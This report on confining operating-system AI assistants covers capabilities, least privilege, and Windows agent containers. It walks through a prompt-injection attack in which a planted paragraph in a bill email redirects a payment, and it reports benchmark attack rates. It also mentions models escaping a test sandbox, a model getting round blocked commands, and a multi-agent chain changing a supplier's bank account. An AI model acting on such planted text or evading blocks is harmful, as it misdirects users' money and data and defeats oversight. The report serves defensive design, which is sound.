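# Least privilege and capability-based design for operating-system AI assistants

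## What an operating-system assistant can do, and how planted text misuses it

An operating-system assistant is an AI agent that acts across a device's files, apps and settings for its user. The device's maker may build it in, or the user may install it and grant it broad permissions. It can typically read mail, open documents, change settings, operate other apps and send messages, and it can pay for things if the user has linked a bank account or card. Much of what it reads comes from other people, who can plant instructions for it in content such as an email or a web page. The model may follow these instructions as if they came from the user, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

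Training makes models less likely to obey planted text but has not eliminated the problem. Designers therefore still have to decide how much a program should be able to do when nobody can fully rely on its judgement. Security researchers have faced other forms of this question since the 1970s, and most of the vocabulary for answering it dates from then.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. An agent is a model run in a loop by an ordinary program called the harness. As Alhindi describes in *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), the harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, which are functions such as "search mail" or "send payment". The model replies with either a plain-text answer or a tool call, which names one tool and fills in its arguments. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation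 and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model answers in text.

The model never accesses the mailbox or the bank directly. It acts only through tool calls that another program carries out, so that program could refuse any of them. The tool results, however, enter the same conversation as the user's request.

A misled agent whose only tools are a weather service and a calculator gives a wrong answer. An assistant with access to a person's own files, mail, apps and settings can do more harm. It works through sessions in which the user has already logged in, it reads an inbox that any stranger can write to, and some of its actions are hard to reverse. Below, a "consequential action" is a tool call that changes something or sends data out, such as a payment, a deletion or an email.

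An agent can overstep even without an attacker. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for companies, compares three ways of handling an invoice. An employee notices odd details and asks a superior. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops at anything outside them. An agent interprets what it finds. In the guide's example, it sees that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the invoices can still be processed. The vendor and the amount may both be within the limits, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. Access to the payment function does not imply permission for a given payment. OpenAI therefore distinguishes an agent's reachable surface (the data, actions and destinations open to it) from its effective blast radius (the harm still possible with controls in place).

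### A bill with a second payee

Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay the electricity bill that came by email this morning. The email contains an amount, a due date and an account number. Further down, an attacker has written a paragraph telling AI assistants that the company has changed banks and that they should use a different account number. The attacker may have taken over the company's mailbox or sent a good imitation of its usual bill. The injection leads to a payment in five steps.

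1. The harness sends the model the user's request and the list of tools. Nothing hostile is in the conversation yet.
2. The model puts out a call to search the mailbox, and then a call to open the message.
3. The harness adds the full text of the message to the conversation, planted paragraph included.
4. The model puts out a payment call, with the amount from the bill and the account number from the planted paragraph.
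5. The harness runs the call. The bank receives a well-formed request from the user's own session and transfers the money, and the assistant reports that it has paid the bill.

Nobody stole a password, no program crashed, and the user reads the closing message they expected, so the fraud may stay hidden until the electricity company sends a reminder.

The same email could instead have told the assistant to forward the last month's messages to an outside address. That attack adds a step the user never asked for, and an assistant without the mail-sending tool could not carry it out. The changed payee is harder to deal with, because the user did ask for a payment and only one argument of the call is wrong. Alhindi found this problem in tests that left an agent only the functions its task needed. About half of the attacks that still succeeded used the payment function, which the agent needed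 to pay a bill, to send money to the attacker.

Models cannot reliably weigh instructions by whether they came from the user or a stranger. The usual explanation, given by Willison (2025) in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is that text from every source ends up in one sequence of tokens. Willison coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form field. Programmers prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of the query before inserting the visitor's input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method does not carry over to prompt injection because it relies on a grammar that separates commands from data, which database languages have and ordinary language lacks.

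### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The assistant in the example could pay the attacker because, like most software, it had ambient authority. This is authority that a program gets from the account it runs under and can use on anything it can name. A word processor that needs access to only one letter can usually open, overwrite or delete every document its user owns. Likewise, an assistant with a logged-in banking session can pay any account whose number it has.

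The classic account of this problem predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in its system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

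Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds each inadequate. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, since users had good reason to name such files. It could not refuse the billing file by name, since the directory held other sensitive files and more would follow. The engineers did add a way for the compiler to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file grew until writing them down took fourteen logical operators. Hardy concluded that the compiler served both the user and the system, with authority from each, and had no means of keeping the two authorities apart. This is why a program is called a confused deputy when a less privileged party tricks it into misusing its authority.

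The bill-paying assistant fits the description closely. The sender of the email has no right to move the user's money, but the assistant does, and it uses that right on an account number the sender chose. The assistant is in a worse position than the Tymshare compiler in one respect, because planted text can influence which tool the model calls as well as what the call acts on. The Tymshare user could choose only which file the compiler wrote to, since the compiler's code fixed everything else.

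Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference to an object together with the right to use it. (The term does not refer here to a model's abilities.) The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not pass one on, and the file's name alone would not open it. Because a capability both identifies a file and grants access to it, users could not make the compiler apply its own authority to a file they chose.

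For the assistant, the equivalent would be a reference that permits payment only to the electricity company. The planted account number would then give the assistant no authority to pay that account. This protection depends heavily on how narrowly the designer defines each reference. A capability for the whole payment function doesn't limit the recipient, which is why attacks of the bill-paying kind succeeded in Alhindi's tests. Somebody also has to decide that the electricity company is the right payee, using better evidence than the email.

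### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Capabilities are one way to carry out the principle of least privilege, that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This principle is the best known of the eight that Saltzer and Schroeder listed for designing protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and designers of agent systems still work from that list. The right-hand column of the table below applies each principle to the electricity bill.

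| Principle | What it requires | With the electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A program holds only the authority its job needs | The assistant can read the message and make one payment, and cannot delete files |
| Fail-safe defaults | Whatever nobody has granted stays closed | A newly installed app is out of the assistant's reach until someone opens it |
| Complete mediation | Every access passes a check | The tenth payment of the day gets the same check as the first |
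| Economy of mechanism | The protecting code is small enough to inspect | A short program compares the payee with a list |
| Separation of privilege | A sensitive step needs two keys | The assistant prepares the payment and the user releases it |
| Open design | Protection does not depend on secrecy | The payee check holds against an attacker who has read its code |
| Least common mechanism | Programs share as little as possible | The part that reads mail and the part that pays have no shared notes file |
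| Psychological acceptability | People can apply the protection correctly without effort | The confirmation shows a name and an amount in plain words |

A design that breaks one of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles may have a problem, and its designers should review it, but the principles are not absolute rules. They can also conflict. An assistant that asks the user to approve every small step satisfies separation of privilege, but the user soon learns to approve without reading.

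Most of the designs that put limits around the model rely on a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks actions against a policy before they take effect. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to the security researcher Anderson, who required that the monitor run on every access, be protected from outside tampering, and be small enough to verify. In the bill-paying case, the monitor could be a program between the harness and the bank that refuses any payee the user has not saved. It would fail the first requirement if the assistant could also pay through the bank's website in a browser, because those payments would bypass it. It would fail the third if a second language model judged the payees, because nobody can verify such a monitor, and planted text may fool it too. A limit can also have an ordinary bug. Alhindi cites the OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 through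 a flaw in the software proxy that was their only way out. Alhindi's own system uses seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines with machine-checked proofs of correctness for certain configurations.

### Trusted data, untrusted data and the attacker

A policy about payees has to separate the sources an assistant may act on from those it may only read. Narisetty and colleagues use the now-standard division. They trust the developer's standing instructions to the model and what the user types. They treat everything else as untrusted: web pages, files, emails, tool results, the output of other agents, and the memory an agent keeps between sessions.

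The user's request to pay the electricity bill is therefore trusted, and the whole email is untrusted, including the correct amount and account number, because the assistant cannot be sure which paragraphs the electricity company wrote. The assistant still cannot ignore untrusted data altogether, because it needs those details to pay the bill. A trusted request can also contain a stranger's text, which the user may have pasted in without noticing what it says.

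The attacker in this literature controls at least one untrusted source, knows how the system works, including its defences, and can rewrite the planted text as often as needed to get past them. The attacker does not control the model's weights or the code that enforces the limits. The goal is to protect the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of the data the agent can reach. Users who try to talk the assistant into something forbidden and devices that already run hostile software are separate problems.

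Alhindi adds a stronger attacker, who runs their own code in place of the agent, for example through a malicious plugin. This worst case is useful because any protection that survives it does not depend on the model's judgment. Alhindi still has to assume that the tools behave as described and that the permissions file lists what its author intended.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers can use two rules of thumb to quickly check how vulnerable an agent is. Willison calls the older one the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can get an agent with all three to fetch the data and send it to the attacker. The third is easy to overlook because an agent can send data out just by loading an image from a web address. Willison gives the example of an email that asks the assistant to forward the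 user's password-reset messages to the sender and then delete them from the inbox.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test. It limits an agent to at most two of three properties within one session: (A) it processes untrustworthy inputs, (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not run autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Meta describes three ways for an email assistant to comply. It can read mail only from trustworthy senders, which removes A; work without any real private data, which removes B; or send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

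Willison (2025) points out in *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, that the trifecta covers only data theft, while the Rule of Two also covers payments, deletions and other changes. Willison objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. A Meta researcher replied that property B was meant to include any system that matters to the user, so an agent without it could change only things of no consequence. Meta still relabelled the pairs "lower risk".

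An operating-system assistant has all three properties almost by definition. In the electricity bill example, it reads a stranger's email, accesses the user's bank account and makes a payment. The rule therefore requires a person's approval, but Meta concedes that people may confirm a warning blindly. Limiting the assistant to email from trustworthy senders would not help if the attacker had taken over the electricity company's real mailbox.

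The Rule of Two can also fail when several agents share the work. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. Only one agent could read supplier email, and each agent, considered alone, followed the rule. The team then received a genuine invoice from a supplier's usual address, with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 23 of 40 runs the agents passed the note along until it reached the coordinating agent, and in 7 the coordinator changed the account. No money was misdirected in those runs, because each invoice was approved before the change, but the next payment would have gone to the new account. The agents all used one small model, GPT-4o mini, so the rates are weak evidence of how stronger models would behave, but the route the note took does not depend on the model.

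### How AgentDojo scores an attack

Many of the numbers in the debate over these designs come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for testing attacks and defences on agents that use tools. It simulates an office workspace (with mail, calendar and files), the chat service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. Each setting has its own tools and invented data, and the tools change that data, so a bank transfer lowers the account's balance.

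Each case pairs a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. In the banking setting, one user task is to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt", and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark inserts the attack text at placeholders in the data where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. The standard attack text is a note written in the user's name that addresses the model by name and asks it to do the attacker's task before the user's. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, so the 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks in the banking setting give 144 cases. The four settings together have 97 user tasks and, in the first release, 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900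 combinations.

Ordinary code does the scoring. It compares the simulated world before and after the run, and may also inspect the agent's final answer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language model as judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge as well. Three figures result:

- the task completion rate without attack, which is the share of user tasks that the agent finishes when nobody interferes;
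- the task completion rate under attack, which is the share of cases in which it finishes the user's task and does nothing harmful besides;
- the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal comes about in full.

Attack success rates need to be read alongside task completion rates. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o finished 69% of tasks without attack and 50% under attack, and the attacker succeeded in 48% of cases. Command R+, a weaker model, finished only a quarter of its tasks, and fewer than 1% of attacks on it succeeded, probably because it was not capable enough to carry out the attacker's tasks. The tests also count partly successful attacks as failures. For example, one travel injection asked the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details, and GPT-4o often did only one of the two.

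In 17% of the original cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack, as with the electricity bill, so no choice of tools can allow the task and prevent the attack. The benchmark also gave the agent one task at a time, whereas an assistant that runs all day on someone's laptop keeps its context across tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues note that such an agent could pick up an instruction to wait until a later task brings the tool the attack needs.

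### Five views on where the protection belongs

Model developers have mostly tried to make the model resist planted instructions by training it to ignore them, screening what it reads and asking the user to approve risky actions. Others would have the operating system confine the assistant like any other program, with permissions and isolation that apply regardless of the model's output. A third group would grant functions task by task, so that an assistant paying a bill can use the payment function for that job and little else. Designers of dual-model systems keep untrusted content away from the planner, the model that decides which tools to call, and have a quarantined model that cannot call tools read it instead. Proponents of information-flow control label data and check the labels before each consequential action, so that the assistant cannot send a payment to an account number from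 a stranger's email unless the user approves that number.

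## The view that the model should resist injection, with screening and user approval

Model developers can defend against injection most directly by training the model to recognise planted instructions and continue with the user's task. The assistant keeps all its tools, so it can still improvise when a request needs an app its designers didn't anticipate. Nobody has to rebuild the harness or predict which tasks people will bring, and protection improves whenever the developer switches to a better-trained model. Stricter designs give up some of this flexibility. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the resulting drop in task completion at up to 30% on AgentDojo, but they consider the comparison unfair because it ignores how often the less strict agents would need a person's approval.

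Training and screening can also prevent harm that involves no tool call. Suppose the paragraph in the electricity bill contained an instruction to warn the user that the power will go off tonight unless they ring a certain number. A monitor that checks payments would not catch this, because the assistant would only be writing a sentence. A model that identified the paragraph as planted would leave the warning out.

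### Training, marking, screening and asking

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text that arrives through a tool should not be able to redirect the agent beyond what the user asked. To strengthen this hierarchy, OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company then trains its assistants against GPT-Red's attacks while trying to preserve their ability to finish legitimate tasks. That ability matters because a model that ignored everything in an email would be safe from injection but could not use the email's contents to pay a bill.

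Marking takes less work than training because it can be applied to a finished model. In spotlighting, the harness puts markers around or through untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. In sandwiching, the harness repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

Classifiers add a check by a separate model. Anthropic runs probes on tool results, which flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the main model acts on it. In its "auto mode", a second classifier checks outgoing tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes these as two layers that an attack would have to defeat separately. Blocking also depends on the agent not trying to get round the block. In OpenAI's tests of how its models react to blocked commands, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, mostly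 by retrying something similar, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never tried.

The last layer is user approval. Some harnesses use fixed rules to decide when to ask. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code lets the agent read freely but requires approval for other tool calls. OpenAI instead gives the model a written confirmation policy that requires it to pause for confirmation before steps such as purchases and certain messages. In OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data did not improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

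These tests covered an agent's own mistakes more broadly than injection. Injection poses a further problem under a written policy because the model decides whether a step needs approval, so an attack that has misled the model may also stop it from asking. A fixed rule avoids that weakness but interrupts users more often, which makes them more likely to approve requests without checking. Even an attentive user might approve the fraudulent electricity payment, because few people have memorized their supplier's account number.

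### Injection rates in the 2026 system cards

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan had held public competitions in which people tried to plant instructions in what agents read, and kept about 1,800 attacks that worked well across different models. The attacks are meant to cause serious harm, such as stolen data, deleted files or unwanted payments. The benchmark measures the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a set number of attempts.

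For Claude Fable 5.1 this chance was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. GPT-6 Astra's figure at fifteen attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's comparison with other companies' models left out Astra. The best of those models was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%. The ranking is rough because OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, whereas Anthropic switched off its injection screening, and the two sets of attacks differed slightly. Both companies have since updated their models, as described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026).

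OpenAI's internal tests show a similar improvement. In August, TechRepublic reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer, and on 3.77% of indirect ones. For Astra, the indirect rate fell to 0.21%.

Fable 5.1's failures on the Gray Swan benchmark were mostly in computer use, where the agent reads the screen and clicks and types as a person would. With fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of computer-use cases, compared with 0.3% in coding and none where the agent called tools directly. An operating-system assistant that handles older apps through the screen is therefore more vulnerable to injection than one that calls their functions.

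Anthropic warns that testing a model on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading, because the model may resist known attacks but fail against new ones. The company also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through practice, and a separate set of browser attacks written by professionals. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The attacker had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario and 10 at each browser scenario.

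| Test | Successful attempts, no injection screening | Successful attempts, with screening | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

The coding figures look alarming next to the 0.3% above, but much of the difference comes from a filter outside the model. The filter is meant to prevent misuse for hacking, and when it is triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on one of its answers. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This result is encouraging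 but hard to interpret, because the filter had already removed many requests and the remaining ones may have been easier to handle. The product's overall rate is what matters to users, and the hacking filter increased their exposure to injection.

The browser result also needs careful interpretation because the attacks were reused. Anthropic's testers had developed them against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. Auto mode stopped all of them, but nobody had written them to get past it.

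### What repetition does to a small rate

With earlier Claude models, the risk can grow quickly with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, that 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed. In a test on screen-based tasks, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Fable 5.1 had two of 14 scenarios broken after 200 attempts at each, a large improvement in seven months.

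Narisetty and colleagues report more points on the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. In agentic coding, Shade succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − 0.953^*k*, which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured curve rises more slowly, probably because the attack succeeds within a few attempts in some scenarios and needs many more in others.

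If someone's inbox receives one such attack a day, an assistant as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 was in these tests would more likely than not carry out a planted instruction within a hundred days. The same formula applied to Astra's 0.21% gives about a 19% chance after a hundred attempts. This is a high estimate for a fixed set of attacks, for the reason just given, but an attacker who learns from failures could exceed it.

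Anthropic points out that an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows its instructions. If 4.7% of attempts succeed, that is about 47 agents, and at 0.1% it is about one. A company that supplies an assistant to a hundred million devices has to count failures across all of them, even if each owner's risk is small.

Anthropic replies that its adaptive tests are deliberately harsh, since real attackers do not know the exact set-up they are targeting and are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. Both points have some force, but they are weaker for an assistant that comes with a popular operating system, because an attacker can buy the same device and practise on it unobserved. The attacker would then lack only the details of a particular user's files and habits.

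### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) provides the strongest evidence against relying on this view. It retested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Those evaluations used attacks chosen without the defence in mind, while Nasr and colleagues let the attacker study each defence and revise the attack until it worked.

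Most of the twelve defences then failed more than 90% of the time. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary, attacks succeeded in over 95% of cases against the marking methods spotlighting and sandwiching, in over 90% against the screening products PromptGuard and Model Armor, and in 96% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. Human attackers reached a 100% success rate.

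Other studies had found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Jia and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods of training models to ignore instructions in data. On one benchmark, attacks optimised against these methods succeeded about 100% of the time against StruQ and 88% against SecAlign. They also examined Attention Tracker, a detector with a perfect score on standard benchmarks. It missed 69% of a different set of injections, and missed all of them once the attacker adapted.

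These defences protected older and weaker models than those of late 2026, so the exact rates do not carry over, but the problem with the testing method remains. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.68% of attempts with the earlier version of Shade and 90.93% with the stronger one, on the same 40 scenarios. The first figure depended as much on the attacker's skill as on the model's robustness. Limits outside the model have had much less testing of this kind, so their low published rates also deserve some caution.

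### Why a database can separate code from data

The remedy for SQL injection depends on the order in which the database receives the command and the visitor's input. In an unsafe website that looks up customers by name, the program pastes whatever the visitor typed into the command, and the database then parses the whole string to work out its grammatical structure. A visitor who types characters with a special meaning can change that structure and so add a command.

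In the safe version, called a parameterised query, the order is different:

1. The program sends the command with an empty slot where the name will go.
2. The database parses the command and fixes its structure, which says "find the row whose name equals the slot".
3. The program sends the visitor's text separately, and the database puts it in the slot.

The parser has finished before the visitor's text arrives, so nothing in that text can become a command, and the database does not need to check whether it looks suspicious. Narisetty and colleagues draw the general lesson that "detection lost and structure won". They also apply it to cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser. Web developers contained that problem by encoding the text so that browsers display it instead of running it.

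A language model receives all text in one sequence. The harness can label some of the text as a tool result, and training can make the model give weight to that label, but nothing fixes the model's plan before an email in the sequence can influence it. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that models do not usefully separate instructions from data and that neither prompting nor further training reliably makes them do so.

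Ordinary language makes it hard, even in principle, to separate instructions from data cleanly. A user may ask the assistant to work through the to-do list in a colleague's email, and the assistant should then follow the instructions in that email. In the electricity bill, the attacker can use a statement instead of an instruction, such as "We have changed banks, and this is our new account number." A model that ignored every command in its data could still believe it. To recognise the fraud, the model would need to know the company's real account, which it could not learn from the wording alone.

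### Fewer incidents without an upper limit

Defenders of training and screening can accept all of this and reply that security rarely depends on guarantees. Spam filters miss some messages and are still worth having. Most people who plant instructions will not spend weeks optimising them against one product, so a layer that stops low-effort attacks prevents losses. The September figures support this reply. Screening cut successful attempts by the stronger coding attacker from 56.87% to 12.80% for Fable 5.1, and no attempts succeeded in the browser tests when screening was used.

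The effect of each added layer is harder to estimate, and a designer cannot find the combined rate by multiplying the published rates of separate layers. That would work only if the layers failed independently, in which case one that let through 10% of attacks and another that let through 2% would together let through 0.2%. In the coding tests, the effect of screening varied by model. Against the stronger attacker, it removed about four fifths of the successful attempts on Opus 5 but only about a fifth of those on Claude Sonnet 5, where the attack success rate fell from 19.47% to 15.76%. One plausible explanation is that the attacks able to fool the more resistant model also looked least suspicious to the screen.

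Narisetty and colleagues accept that such layers have value but object to treating them as a limit on what an attacker can achieve. OpenAI has also called injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". How much the remaining risk matters depends on what the tool can do. A 0.2% chance of a badly sorted inbox is a nuisance the user can undo, but the same chance of an irreversible bank transfer, repeated with every message a stranger sends, is a reason to restrict the transfer itself.

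## The view that the operating system should confine the assistant

A program has to go through the operating system whenever it opens a file, connects to a website or takes control of another program's window. The operating system can refuse any of these requests, regardless of which company trained the model or how convincing the text that misled it was. Supporters of this approach want the operating system to set outer limits for every assistant on the device, so that a prompt injection the model misses can do damage only within those limits.

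Microsoft argues that Windows should confine agents in *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), writing that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". In its example, which involves no attacker, a developer asks a coding agent to update a website. The agent needs to change the site's files, and it may also need to read the live server's configuration to learn how the site runs. It may then decide that editing the configuration is the quickest way to finish, and break the live site. If the operating system lets the agent read the configuration but not write to it, the edit fails even if nobody predicted why the agent might attempt it.

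The harness could check tool calls in much the same way, but many agents now write and run their own code. A script the model writes can open a file directly, without calling the harness's tools, and so bypass any check on them. The operating system still checks the script's access to the file. Its checks also apply if an attacker has replaced the agent's code through a malicious plugin, which is the worst case Alhindi considers.

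Confinement may also reduce the number of approvals an assistant needs. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Jaloza (2026) reports that human review made Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft cloud agent, safer but less autonomous, while standing credentials (keys that are always valid) preserved its autonomy but increased the risk. Microsoft sought a compromise by moving control from the model to the software that runs it. An agent that can't reach anything valuable needs little supervision, but this will rarely be true of an assistant that handles its owner's mail and money.

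### A separate Windows account for the agent

Microsoft announced its first version of this confinement for Windows 11 in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) and began giving it to testers in November. The assistant, Copilot Actions, clicks, types and scrolls in the user's apps. It runs under its own account in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop.

A separate account limits which files the agent can reach, because Windows keeps a list for each file of the accounts that may read or change it. A program that the user starts usually runs under the user's account, so it can read or change everything the user owns. A program running under the agent's account can read or change only files whose lists include that account. The user can share a folder with the agent as they would with a relative who uses the same computer.

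The feature is off by default. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn it on, and this enables it for everyone who uses the device. In the first test versions, turning it on also gave agents read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The only way to keep agents out of these folders was to turn the whole feature off. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) pointed out that this fitted poorly with Microsoft's assurance that agents would have limited permissions. By December, Microsoft had added a consent prompt and a choice for each agent between "allow always", "ask every time" and "never allow".

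That choice still covers all six folders. A user who wants the assistant to open an electricity bill in Downloads must also give it access to Documents, which may contain tax returns. Access to apps is even less restricted, because an agent in the workspace can by default use any app installed for all users of the computer. This default conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

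Suppose the user now asks an assistant in this workspace to pay the electricity bill. The agent's account would normally have its own browser profile, without the user's logged-in banking session, so the user would first have to sign in to the mailbox and the bank inside the workspace. This is safer, because an attacker who hijacked the assistant while it was sorting photographs would find no bank session to misuse. Once the user has signed in to both, however, the assistant can read the planted paragraph and pay the attacker. Windows would not block the payment, because it does not touch a protected file. The assistant no longer has the user's ambient authority, but it has a smaller ambient authority of its own and can still misuse that as a confused deputy.

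The separate account does help afterwards, because Windows can attribute actions to the agent, so the user could find out that the assistant had made the transfer. The bank's records would probably show only an ordinary payment from the customer's session.

Microsoft's stated principles go further than these controls, requiring users to approve all requests for their data and all actions taken. But in the October announcement, Microsoft wrote only that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive steps. Whether the false payment goes through could depend on which statement the product follows and whether the user checks the account number.

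### Microsoft Execution Containers

An agent that only has to run a short script doesn't need a whole workspace. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which give developers several strengths of containment under one kind of policy.

1. The developer, or a company's IT department, lists the files and network destinations that the task requires.
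2. MXC selects a container that can enforce the list.
3. The agent's code runs inside the container, and Windows refuses any request for something the list leaves out.
4. The list itself stays outside the container, so neither the agent nor code it has written can add to it.

The table shows the main options that Microsoft described in June.

| Form of containment | What separates the agent from the user | Intended use | Status in June 2026 |
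|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | A boundary around a process within the user's own environment | Running code that a model has just written | Preview due shortly |
| Session isolation | A separate Windows session and account, without access to the user's desktop, clipboard or input devices | Long jobs that run alongside the user's work | Preview due shortly, at first only for non-interactive sessions |
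| Micro-VM | A lightweight virtual machine with hardware-backed isolation | Sensitive data or untrusted outside code | Planned |
| Windows 365 for Agents | A separate PC in Microsoft's cloud | Companies that run many agents | Available, with MXC support planned |

Session isolation most resembles the agent workspace. Windows gives the session its own identity, either local or from Entra (Microsoft's identity service for organisations), and records everything done in the container under that identity. The separation also stops the agent from typing into the user's windows or drawing a false dialog box over them, which protects any approval prompt that appears on the user's side.

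Microsoft cites models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as a reason for adding micro-VMs, which would put a stronger barrier around risky work and use fewer resources than full virtual machines. A small verified kernel such as seL4 takes this isolation further.

MXC became generally available in October 2026. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that policies for managing its process containers through Intune, Microsoft's tool for administering company devices, would follow "soon". Microsoft also said that Entra's part in distinguishing agents from people was still to come. By June, GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, had already adopted process isolation, and the agent OpenClaw was running its main components on Windows through MXC.

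For the electricity bill, the developer would have to list the user's mail server and the bank as permitted destinations. The assistant then could not upload the user's files to the attacker's server or leak data by loading an image from the attacker's web address. The false payment would still go through because the bank is on the list, and a filter that only compares destinations cannot read the account number inside the encrypted request. Forwarding last month's messages would also work, because the assistant would send them to the user's own mail server, which is on the list, and that server would deliver them to the attacker.

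A second limitation is that developers decide what to put in the container. Microsoft suggests several possibilities, from generated code alone to the entire agent. If only the generated code is inside, a payment tool that the harness runs outside the container is not subject to the list. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a set-up in which the agent stays in the user's session and its tool calls "can" run in containers. If a developer doesn't use MXC, the agent runs with the user's full authority, as most desktop software does. A company can require MXC isolation through its device policies, but home users usually have no IT department to do this, so the protection MXC gives them at present depends largely on developers choosing to use it carefully.

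### The rules for connectors

Agents can also reach Windows apps through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that lets an agent find and call tools offered by other software. A program that offers these tools is an MCP server, known in Windows as an agent connector. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) warned that planted text could turn an agent with such tools into a confused deputy. In a simple chat app, such an injection might leak some data, but with MCP it could let the attacker run code on the computer.

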